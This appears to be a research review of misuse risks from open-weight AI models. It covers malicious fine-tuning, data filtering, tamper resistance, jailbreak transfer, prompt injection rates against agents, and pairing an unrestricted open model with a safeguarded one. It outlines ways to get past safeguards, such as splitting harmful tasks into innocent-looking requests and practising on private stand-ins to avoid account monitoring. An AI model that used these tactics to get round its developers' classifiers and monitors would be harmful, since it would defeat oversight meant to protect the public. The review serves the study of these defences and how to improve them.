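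The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Web browsing did not help much either. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. More practice at hacking puzzles did little to fix these weaknesses.

#### How much the study can establish

The study is good evidence that an expensive attempt to make gpt-oss more dangerous would not have taken it far beyond what already existed in mid-2025. It is a much better test than counting how often the released model refuses. But "worst case" is too strong, because an attacker might collect better data, build better software around the model, or train it on the biology texts that OpenAI filtered out before pretraining. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge all three.

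Most of the biology tests were also harmless substitutes for dangerous work. They measured whether a model could answer questions or spot mistakes, and nobody tested whether a novice using the model could succeed in a laboratory.

OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open models it compared with gpt-oss, so it probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. A smaller addition would strengthen the case for releasing gpt-oss, but the comparison doesn't show how dangerous the DeepSeek or Kimi models could have become with the same fine-tuning.

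The hacking results are the most out of date, because about a year later Kimi K3 completed an entire simulated attack without any malicious fine-tuning. If gpt-oss gained little from hacking practice because it was a poor agent, a better agent might gain more.

#### Whether developers tested later models this way

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. Only OpenAI's documentation described tests of a model after deliberate tampering. The other developers may have run such tests, but outsiders could not rely on unreported results.

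The evidence from 2026 is less clear. Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release. They describe GLM-5.3's staged release but do not say whether anyone fine-tuned the model maliciously. AISI's July 2026 results are not worst-case estimates either. Public worst-case evidence is therefore thinner for the most capable open models than for gpt-oss, a considerably weaker model.

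### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can try to limit what an attacker gains by removing refusals. If a model never learned how to do something dangerous, the attacker has to teach it, which is harder than removing refusals.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts closely related to biological threats. Their filter first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, and more than 90% of documents passed without being flagged. The full version then used a small classifier to select which flagged documents to remove, while a stricter version removed them all. The full filter took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

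The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about dangerous biology, but about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps, over ten times as many as the comparison defences withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge.

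An attack of ten thousand steps is cheap. Each one took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost between $100 and $140 at a rental price of $3 to $4 per chip-hour. Casper and colleagues make the same point about tamper resistance in general and say it is unclear whether finding suitable training data would hold attackers back. The experiment shows that filtering is much better than the alternatives, but not that it would stop a determined team.

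#### Where filtering fails

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract of a relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A model with a search tool could find such material itself.

How much this matters depends on the task. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little when the information is easy to find, because a person could find it without the model. This is convincing for a single fact in a single paper, but less so for a project that involves choosing among hundreds of papers and noticing what they leave out. Human experts search their own fields better than novices do, and the same may be true of models, though Casper and colleagues know of no direct test in large models.

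Adding circuit breaking, which is further training that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, helped filtered models resist answering even when the prompt contained the relevant information. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. They also trained models on false information about biological threats and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

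Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for whole areas of science or engineering, and that it does not durably protect against toxic language or in very narrow scientific topics. Hacking is especially hard to filter because the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write and defend it. A developer might not be able to remove one without damaging the other.

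OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable model without that reduction. Casper and colleagues treat this as a failure of filtering, but a model can learn a fact from half as many documents. The result is therefore compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the relevant documents altogether. Together, the two results suggest that partial filtering may achieve very little.

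In late 2026, Tse and colleagues still ranked filtering among the most durable defences. The main uncertainty is whether it works as well on much larger models, which may learn more from the few dangerous documents that any filter misses. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to protect a model after pretraining. According to *A Few Steps Further* (2026), the attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still generally capable, so a defence succeeds if it prevents either. It can keep the model refusing, or make the model lose its general abilities when someone trains the refusals away.

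One common method is to simulate the attack during safety training. The developer repeatedly fine-tunes the model towards harmful answers, measures how quickly its behaviour changes, and adjusts the starting weights so that the same attack works less well. Other methods try to disrupt how the model processes harmful topics internally or make it "unlearn" them.

The results have been disappointing. Casper and colleagues note that inventors of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold for only several hundred training steps, and many fail within dozens. A defence that works well against the attack its inventors had in mind may work poorly against one with different settings, and an attacker who has the weights chooses the data, the settings and when to stop.

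Hossain and colleagues found much the same when they applied seven defences to each of three models. The best known, TAR, simulates attacks during training. It reduced the average harmfulness score under deliberate attack from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. A version that TAR's inventors had published did better against the worst attack, lowering the score by 0.12. But even before any attack, that version scored about 18% on the general test, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Few developers or users would want a model with that much damage.

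The defences did better against a weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. When Hossain and colleagues tuned one defence, Booster, against this attack, the attacked Qwen3-8B had a harmfulness score of 0.07, compared with 0.56 without the defence. Tamper-resistant training may therefore help against careless fine-tuning or someone who gives up quickly. Against the full-strength attack, the score was still at least 0.82 with every tuned defence.

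*Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the developer publishes most of the weights in a form that users can train but protects a small safety-critical part, for example by freezing or encrypting it. The proposal does not cover attackers who bypass, replace or independently retrain the protected part, on the grounds that this costs far more than ordinary fine-tuning. That limit is reasonable if the aim is to stop casual misuse, but the attacker in OpenAI's study, with millions of dollars to spend on computing, could afford much more than ordinary fine-tuning.

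The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the real-world effectiveness of all these techniques as an evidence gap. Based on current results, filtering is more promising than tamper-resistant training because it leaves an attacker with more work to do. Tamper-resistant training mostly tries to protect a behaviour, while the underlying knowledge stays in the model.

### The marginal-risk argument

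If defences in the weights are unreliable, a developer deciding whether to publish a model has to assume attackers will get all of its abilities. The usual argument for publishing anyway, based on marginal risk, is that if a new open model is no better at dangerous tasks than one anybody can already download, withholding it protects almost nobody and deprives researchers and businesses of it.

OpenAI relied partly on this argument. Wallace and colleagues found that, on most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss, and they judged that even the fine-tuned version added only a little risk. The reasoning is sound for a single decision if the developer compares the right things. Two models with similar test scores can still differ in how cheap they are to run, how easy they are to fine-tune and how often they make things up. Comparing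 an open model with a closed one also requires an estimate of how much an attacker could get out of the closed model despite its safeguards.

The argument has a more serious weakness when developers use it repeatedly, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose every developer agrees to publish only if its model scores no more than four points above the best existing open model on some test of dangerous capability, which is about gpt-oss's lead over DeepSeek on SecureBio's tests. Because this rule doesn't limit the total increase, ten such releases could raise the best open model's score by 40 points, even though each developer could truthfully say that its own model had added little.

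Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, meaning the total danger of what the model makes possible. Tse and colleagues similarly propose regularly reviewing how far capabilities have risen over many releases. They also argue that the acceptable level should depend on how well society can defend itself, so a model that is too dangerous to publish one year might be acceptable after defences improve.

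An absolute limit would stop the gradual climb only if all the leading developers observed it. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Once it does, the cautious company gains little safety by withholding an equivalent model, and the marginal-risk argument applies again. The least cautious developer near the frontier can therefore set the baseline for everyone else.

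## Open models as tools for attacking a closed model's safeguards

An attacker who wants a closed model to help with something it refuses needs a jailbreak, and an open-weight model can help find one in two ways. The attacker can study it in private, as a stand-in, to find inputs that may also work on the closed model. The attacker can also have it run the attack by writing attempts, reading the closed model's replies and revising. People tire of this work after a few hours and most safety-trained models refuse to do it, but an open model without refusals will continue for as long as someone pays for the computing.

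### Why weaknesses carry over between models

An attacker who has a model's weights can measure how a small change to an input affects the model's chance of complying, which is hard to work out from a closed model's answers and refusals. In 2023, Zou and colleagues searched for jailbreaks on open models and found that some also worked on closed ones, including ChatGPT. Later work using open models as stand-ins for closed ones builds on that result.

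Weaknesses likely carry over between models partly because developers train on much of the same public text and teach refusal with similar examples. Their models may therefore separate harmful from harmless requests in similar ways and make some of the same mistakes. Distillation probably makes the models more alike. There is no reason to expect a weakness to carry over if it comes from a peculiarity of one model's training.

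A stand-in also resembles only part of the target. Developers don't publish their classifiers or monitoring systems, so an input that works on the stand-in may fail against the full system.

Attacks still carry over between models in 2026, but how often depends heavily on the target. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a large public competition in which people tried to redirect AI agents with prompt injections. Gray Swan, which ran the competition, later helped to build a benchmark of 1,130 attacks that had worked across several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that, among newer models, these attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's less capable models, and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. Because the benchmark keeps only attacks that transferred well, it overstates how often an ordinary attack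 would carry over. It also tests transfer between models in general, rather than from open models to closed ones.

Most published jailbreak methods don't use a stand-in. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), lists 34 methods, of which 25 only send queries to the target and three combine queries with a stand-in. The other six need the target's weights, so they threaten a closed model only if attacks developed on an open model also work on it. A count of published methods is a rough guide to what attackers do, but Xu and colleagues also consider query-only methods the more practical threat because anyone with chat access can use them.

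### How attack success depends on the capability gap

The best measurements of models as attackers come from Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They removed the refusals from 22 open-weight models and tested them against 29 targets, in more than 600 attacker-target pairs. In over 150 of these, the target was a leading closed model.

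Each attacker tried to get harmful answers to 50 standard requests, using four published methods and up to 25 attempts per request. A separate model judged the answers. The attack success rate for each pair of attacker and target is the share of requests on which at least one attempt worked, under the method that worked best for that pair.

Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable attackers succeeded more often and that more capable targets were harder to jailbreak. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. An attacker's success correlated more strongly with its scores in social sciences such as psychology than in science and mathematics. Good attackers may therefore rely partly on persuasion, although the study shows only a correlation, and the exam doesn't measure persuasion directly.

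The researchers then fitted a curve to the results using odds. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), so a 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1. For an attacker that scores a on the exam and a target that scores t, the capability gap is the difference in their log-odds:

gap = ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(t/(1 − t))

If s is the attack success rate, the median fit across targets is:

ln(s/(1 − s)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

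When attacker and target are equally capable, the predicted success rate is 31%. Doubling the target's odds of answering an exam question correctly divides the odds of a successful attack by about 3.3 (2^1.73).

The success rates come from putting invented attacker and target scores of 60%, 75% and 90% into the fitted curve.

| | Target scores 60% | Target scores 75% | Target scores 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
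| Attacker scores 60% | 31% | 12% | 2% |
| Attacker scores 75% | 60% | 31% | 6% |
| Attacker scores 90% | 91% | 75% | 31% |

If open models still score 60% when the closed target has improved from 60% to 90%, attacks almost stop working. If both improve together, the success rate stays at 31%. If a company keeps the same model, which scores 75%, in service while open attackers improve from 60% to 90%, the success rate rises from 12% to 75%. On this curve, a frontier developer's exposure depends on how closely open models follow its own, and a closed model left in service becomes easier to attack as open models improve.

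Panfilov and colleagues also use the curve to predict that human testers will become less effective. They represent a human as an attacker with a fixed exam score of 89.8%, so the human's predicted success falls as targets improve. This is the least convincing use of the curve, because people who are good at jailbreaking learn from each success, and an exam score is a poor measure of that skill.

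#### How far to trust the curve

A version of the curve fitted to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models as targets also predicted the results for closed models that the researchers had left out of the fit. But all of those closed models were more capable than every attacker, so this result does not test the curve's predictions for attackers stronger than their targets. The curve's extreme values are also unreliable. At a gap of −3.5, the median fit gives a success rate of about 0.1%, whereas the study reports only that measured rates in that region stayed at or below 20%.

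Four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than their exam scores predicted. Three belonged to the Llama 2 family, which is also known for refusing harmless requests, and the fourth appears to have been trained to resist attacks. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. Safety training can make a model much more robust than its capability suggests, but a developer may not maintain this, especially if it annoys ordinary users.

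For frontier systems in 2026, the curve is probably a better guide to the direction of change than to actual success rates. If open and closed models both score near the top of the exam, the gap between them is small, and the curve gives a success rate of roughly a third of requests. But according to Anthropic, an automated attacker run by Gray Swan against Opus 5's safeguards completed none of a set of hacking tasks, with 150 attempts at each. Those tasks were different and probably harder, since getting a harmful answer is easier than getting working code. Still, the contrast suggests that safety training and outer safeguards now matter much more than the curve implies.

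The study also left out attackers trained specifically to jailbreak other models. These attackers could be much better at jailbreaking than their exam scores suggest, although earlier ones often did poorly against newer targets.

### What a jailbroken model can still do

A jailbreak can get a model to comply but still produce a useless answer, because a strange or convoluted input can make the model less capable. Researchers call this loss of ability the jailbreak tax. Nikolić and colleagues (2025) found that it ranged from almost nothing to over 90%, depending on the method. The highest losses came from methods in which another model rewrites the request, including two of the four methods that Panfilov and colleagues used. Some of the successful attacks counted in the capability-gap curve may therefore have been of little use to an attacker.

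In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested whether the tax still applies to stronger models. They ran 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice biology questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, or 20.4 percentage points. Opus 4.6, reasoning at maximum effort, lost 7.7%, or 7.1 points.

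Part of the difference may come from the extra reasoning, which Haiku did not get. But the wider pattern supports the conclusion that stronger models lose less performance when jailbroken. Weak models often failed to understand complicated jailbreak prompts, while stronger ones understood and answered them.

The loss also depended on the task. Averaged over all the models, the loss from jailbreaks was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly needed recall. In a preliminary test, the average loss was 40% when a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals carried out a longer biology task as an agent. An attacker who wants a fact would therefore lose little, but one who wants a model to run a whole project might lose much more.

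These results matter for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release. A developer might argue that any jailbreak complicated enough to get past its classifiers would also leave the model too confused to be dangerous. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this argument without testing the particular model, jailbreak and task. The question-answering results support that advice well, and the agent result is not a strong reason to reject it, because some jailbreaks may reduce performance very little even when the average loss is 40%.

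The amount of performance lost to a jailbreak also affects whether an attacker would bother with a closed model. On four of the five tests, jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum effort scored within a few points of its predecessor, Opus 4.5, working normally. An attacker who has an open model about as good as Opus 4.5 therefore gains little from the jailbreak, and could use the open model instead to avoid the risk of being caught. A 7.7% loss won't deter attackers if the closed model is far ahead of open ones.

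The study is limited because it used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones and tested models from only one developer. Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the averages mix attacks that would work today with many that wouldn't. None of the jailbreaks needed a language model to write them, so the study can't show whether the heavy losses that Nikolić and colleagues found with attacker models have also shrunk.

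### Prompt injection against frontier agents

A prompt injection attack on an AI agent requires only a way to put text where the agent will read it, not an account with the agent's developer. An open model can write that text and can also stand in for the agent while the attacker practises.

The Opus 5 card gives unusually detailed figures. For coding and for computer use, where the model operates a screen directly, an automated tool from Gray Swan made 200 attempts per scenario. For browsing, Anthropic used attacks from professional testers, with ten attempts per scenario. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The models reasoned before acting in all of these tests.

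| Setting | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with safeguards | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browsing | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

Against Opus 5 alone, only about one in 180 coding attempts worked, but the attacker eventually succeeded in a third of the scenarios. The second figure matters more for an attacker who can keep trying. Real attackers would usually do worse, because they can't practise on the exact situation they are attacking, and repeated failures may give them away.

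The coding comparison may also overstate Opus 5's resistance to attack relative to Opus 4.8. The tool had practised on an earlier set of models before Anthropic used it on the latest ones. If that earlier set included Opus 4.8, the tool had an advantage against Opus 4.8 that it lacked against Opus 5.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its hopeful headline on the browsing result, but also cites OpenAI's admission in December that the problem may never be fully solved. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a very good result, but it is statistically compatible with attacks succeeding in about 2% of similar scenarios, and new attacks may differ from those tested.

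In February, Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 reported that a single attack in computer use succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards, according to VentureBeat. The same card reported no successful attacks in coding, yet a few months later Opus 4.8 failed in more than half of the coding scenarios, so a perfect score in one test was a poor guide to the next. A stronger attacker probably explains some of the change, and the newer model may also have been weaker, since its own card reported worse coding results than Opus 4.7's.

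#### Comparing developers

Opus 5 did best on the benchmark of 1,130 attacks, with a 2.0% chance that an attack would succeed at least once in 15 attempts. Among other companies' models, Meta's Muse Spark did best at 16.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol had a 20.0% chance. Anthropic published this comparison and has an interest in the result, but it tested its own models without their extra safeguards, while the other companies' models may have had theirs.

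Single attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, nearly twice the rate measured for 15 attempts, so the successes must be concentrated in certain scenarios.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to prompt injections in outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in OpenAI's own tests, meaning the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. This looks better than some of Anthropic's figures, but VentureBeat warned against comparing the two companies' earlier results, which came from different attackers, settings and measures. VentureBeat also found that Google and Meta gave no prompt injection figures in their cards.

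TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 resisted injections typed directly into the chat better than injections that arrived through tools. Attackers outside the conversation have to use those that arrive through tools.

### What the defences achieve

#### Classifiers

Anthropic's current classifier evaluates a request and its answer together, which helps when neither looks dangerous alone. OpenAI says it has added classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of hacking.

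Classifiers stop most known jailbreaks, so they protect well against people who reuse published ones, but they can still fail against a well-resourced attacker. When Zhu and colleagues tried their 28 jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology requests, Anthropic's classifier caught nearly every attempt for most of the jailbreaks. But the strongest attack got past the classifier 92–100% of the time and reduced the models' ability by less than 5%.

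How well safeguards prevent prompt injection depends on their quality. In browser tests on Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that its old safeguards reduced the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. For Sonnet 4.5, the old safeguards reduced the rate from 13.8% to 10.8%, and the improved ones reduced it to 1.9%. With Opus 4.8, safeguards nearly eliminated successful attacks in the browser but made little difference in computer use. The browser safeguards check incoming material and block dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both.

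Developers also have to decide what the classifiers should block, because blocking more would stop more attackers but also more defenders. Opus 5 will look for flaws in source code, which helps programmers fix their own software, but its classifiers block the same work on compiled programs.

#### Account monitoring

A classifier usually judges one conversation at a time, while monitoring can link a user's many failed attempts across conversations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. This should help against an attacker model that needs hundreds of tries. The overview does not report how many attackers the company catches or how many tries they make first, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

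Using an open model as a stand-in weakens monitoring in particular, because the attacker tests attacks on a private machine, where most of the failures occur, and sends only the promising ones to the closed model. Spreading attempts over several accounts has a similar effect. Monitoring is probably most useful against attacks that need repeated feedback from the real system, which no open model can supply.

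#### Developers' own attacker models

Developers can also use attacker models. OpenAI trained one called GPT-Red, which it keeps separate from the models it releases, and used the injections GPT-Red wrote to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. That alone is limited evidence of broader resistance, because a model can learn to recognise patterns in one attacker's attacks and remain vulnerable to another's.

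For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI therefore took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker it had not used in training. Astra also resisted attackers that adapted over a whole conversation, and differed considerably from those in training, better than earlier models did. This is better evidence of general robustness, though OpenAI designed both the training and the test attackers.

On OpenAI's hacking jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that gain may come from the choice of prompts. OpenAI built its fixed jailbreak tests from attacks on earlier GPT models, and if it built the hacking tests the same way, they would favour a new model.

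Anthropic's equivalent attacker is a model without refusals that can call the safeguarded model up to 400 times per task. It receives notice when a request is blocked and can go back to try another approach. An attack counts as successful only if it produces a working result, such as software that encrypts a victim's files. Anthropic reports a very low success rate against Opus 5. Outside testers at Trajectory Labs completed one task in about 100 hours, using a method they did not expect to work widely. 10a Labs completed none in about 16 hours. These results are encouraging, but a criminal group could spend far longer.

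For now, developers have an advantage in this kind of testing because they can use attackers built from models stronger than any open one. But a system that passes these tests can later be attacked with better open models. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that developers test how well new models can attack other systems before releasing them, and that companies retest the systems they already run whenever a substantially stronger open model comes out.

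## Pairing an unrestricted open model with a safeguarded frontier model

An attacker can sometimes get useful help from a frontier model without a jailbreak by giving it only the difficult, innocent-looking steps of a harmful project and using an unrestricted open model for the easier, openly harmful ones. Because the frontier model never produces anything openly harmful, its refusal training and the classifiers that check single requests may not block the attacker.

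Suppose someone wants a sonnet making fun of her brother's haircut. Suppose also that the frontier model writes good sonnets but refuses to mock real people, while the open model will mock anyone but writes sonnets that don't scan. All figures here are invented. The open model alone succeeds 5% of the time and the frontier model alone 2%. But the frontier model will write an ordinary sonnet about a haircut, and does it well 90% of the time. If the open model can then add the jokes without ruining the metre 60% of the time, the pair succeeds 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.6).

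This only works if the task can easily be split into independent parts. If the jokes depend on the rhymes, the open model has to rewrite most of the poem, and the pair does little better than the open model alone.

### The first experiments

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested the idea on models that are now long out of date. In one experiment, the goal was to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The frontier model wrote a sound program, and the weaker model added the flaw. Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus together succeeded on 43% of 300 tasks, while neither managed more than about 3% alone. Llama also managed only about 3% when it split the task and did both parts itself, so the improvement came from using the second model, not from splitting the task.

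Other pairs gained less. Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Opus, while Mixtral 8x7B rose only from 25% to 31%. On hacking scripts, which are harder to split into subtasks, working with Opus raised Mixtral's success rate from 11% to 22%.

Claude wrote the tasks and GPT-4 judged the answers, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Jones and colleagues also did not exhaustively try to jailbreak the frontier models, and jailbreaking might have worked better than pairing. Their more lasting point is that a model that is safe at release can become useful to attackers later, when somebody publishes another model that complements it.

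### Measuring uplift

A year later, in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) noted that newer frontier models did not refuse the example tasks from the 2024 study. They also found that web searches and unrestricted open models could solve most existing safety tests. An attacker would not need to combine an open model with a frontier model for these tasks.

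Their threat model has an attacker who runs a weak, unrestricted model privately and is also a customer of a strong, safeguarded one. The attacker wants to complete a harmful task without the strong model refusing or its developer noticing. The developer can see everything this customer asks the strong model, but not what the weak model does. The benchmark scores the attack by its uplift:

uplift = success rate using both models − success rate of the weak model alone

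In the sonnet example, the uplift is 49 percentage points (54 − 5).

The researchers kept a question only if weak models usually got it wrong, safety-trained models refused it, and strong models willing to answer it agreed on the answer. About 1% of the questions they generated met these criteria, leaving 50 multiple-choice questions in biology and 15 in cybersecurity.

GPT-5 got about 1% of the biology questions right when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best of four jailbreak methods raised this to 19%. Pairing GPT-5 with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave 45%, or 51% after the researchers trained Qwen to divide questions better. Qwen scored roughly 30% when it did every step itself, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

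Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused less often, the best jailbreak reached 89% and pairing reached 79–82%. Pairing therefore seems to matter most against models that refuse more often. But GPT-5 refused about half of the smaller, innocent-looking questions, so dividing a task does not guarantee that the model will answer every request.

The uplift also depends on the open model. The table gives the percentage of biology questions answered correctly with three larger ones.

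| Open model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34 | 71 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68 | 78 | 88 |
| Qwen3 235B | 73 | 73 | 85 |

Qwen3 gained nothing from GPT-5. Llama gained the most, partly because it refused some questions when asked directly, and an attacker could have removed those refusals. A low uplift can be worrying if it means that the open model is now capable enough on its own. The figures are rough, since each question is worth two percentage points and the researchers treated agreement between strong models as the correct answer.

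Pairing can also work when the weaker model directs the stronger one. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of difficult hacking puzzles alone, but it solved 37–40% when it directed agents running the stronger GPT-5.2, each of which saw only part of the task.

### Training the open model on harmless answers

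In these experiments, the attacker needs the frontier model for every new task. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, tested an attack with longer-lasting effects. They took open models that don't refuse requests and fine-tuned them on a frontier model's answers to harmless technical questions. The models then did better on harmful tasks in a closely related area, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. This method needs far less data than copying a model's general abilities.

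The study measures the improvement as the share of the gap between the two models that the training closes:

recovered gap = (score after training − open model's original score) ÷ (frontier model's score − open model's original score)

If the open model scores 40 before training and 56 after, and the frontier model scores 80, the recovered gap is 16 ÷ 40, or 40%. A result above 100% means the trained model outscores the frontier model.

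Llama 3.3 70B recovered about 39% of the gap to an unrestricted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the smallest open model in the study recovered 25%. When Llama trained on answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus, it recovered 71%. That figure is still measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Llama was probably much further behind Opus than behind Sonnet.

Another AI model scored the answers by comparing them with reference answers. It agreed with human experts about which of two answers was better 88% of the time, but it caught only about half of the mistakes the researchers had planted. One wrong detail can make technical instructions useless, so recovering 39% of a gap in scores doesn't mean getting 39% of the way to a working result.

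Safeguards on the frontier model reduced the benefit but did not remove it. Llama recovered 51% of the gap when trained on openly harmful answers and 34% when trained on harmless ones. Kaunismaa and colleagues also tested an experimental classifier system so strict that it refused 99.9% of their original harmless questions. Training on harmless answers that the system allowed still recovered about half of the gap. Blocking this route would therefore mean refusing many legitimate requests.

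Harmless answers from less closely related subjects helped much less, which suggests Llama was learning the subject and not just imitating Claude's style. A developer might therefore be able to restrict a fairly narrow field, perhaps to vetted users, instead of science in general.

### Would a search engine or a textbook do as well?

One objection is that if the frontier model's answers are harmless, the same information may already be in a library or on the web. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested part of this objection by training the open models on textbooks and, separately, on the open models' own answers. Both methods improved the models only slightly or made them worse, even though the textbook data was larger than the set of frontier answers.

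This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that any text on the subject would be enough. But the textbooks were at school and undergraduate level, and a determined person could read specialist papers. Reading a book is also different from training a model on it.

AISI's study of laboratory plans offers a more direct comparison. Non-experts using frontier models did much better than people who had only the internet. The study didn't test pairs of models, but it suggests that a capable model provides help beyond what a search engine does. Much of that help probably comes from choosing, combining and correcting information that is already public.

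The objection still holds for many tasks, including most of the older safety tests that web searches could solve. A fair measure of uplift would subtract the success rate of the attacker's best alternative, whether that is a search engine, a textbook or the latest open model, but the 2025 benchmark's formula subtracts only the weak model's own score.

The open models in these experiments have also dated quickly. The strongest came out in 2025, and an attacker in late 2026 could start with GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. The open model alone may now be enough for tasks that once needed a pair. Frontier models have improved too, so a pair may now help with harder tasks, but the published results are a poor guide to how much.

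### Monitoring many requests together

A detector that judges one request at a time has little evidence of misuse when every request looks harmless. The 2025 benchmark tested this with Llama Guard, Meta's open safety classifier. Even after training on examples of the attacks, Llama Guard had an AUC of 0.76 on divided tasks, compared with 0.89 on jailbreaks. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

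Brown and colleagues then kept each user's most suspicious requests, up to 30 of them, and had a model judge them together. This raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 with Llama Guard as the judge, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger Llama 3 70B. The history helps much more if the judge can work out how the requests are related.

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tried keeping a checklist for each user. Experts list the components that an attack requires, and the system ticks off each one that the AI model has produced for that user. Later harmless sessions do not erase the ticks. The system raises an alarm when the user has enough components of any one attack.

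Judging each session separately caught only 45% of the attacks, though 96% of its alarms were correct. The checklist caught 75%. A simpler method, which showed a model the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history, caught 72%, so most of the gain came from looking across sessions.

The checklist covers only attacks that experts have thought of. The test assumed that attackers kept to one account and did not adapt, and every piece of the task went to one AI model. If an attacker used a pair of models, the open model would handle the most incriminating pieces privately, so the checklist would probably fill more slowly.

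The 2026 monitor from Brown and colleagues groups similar conversations from different user accounts. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reviews the relevant conversations together. The researchers tested the monitor on attacks in which gpt-oss directed GPT-5.2, and it had access only to GPT-5.2's side of them. With 100 times as much harmless traffic as attack traffic, it caught 65.8% of the attacks, compared with 55% for an ordinary monitor. Both monitors wrongly refused 1.47% of harmless conversations. The extra delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic.

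Six testers then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. The researchers used the weaknesses they found to improve it, but a sufficiently careful attacker could still avoid detection. Unexpectedly, the monitor also helped catch ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused variations of the same attempt across sessions and accounts.

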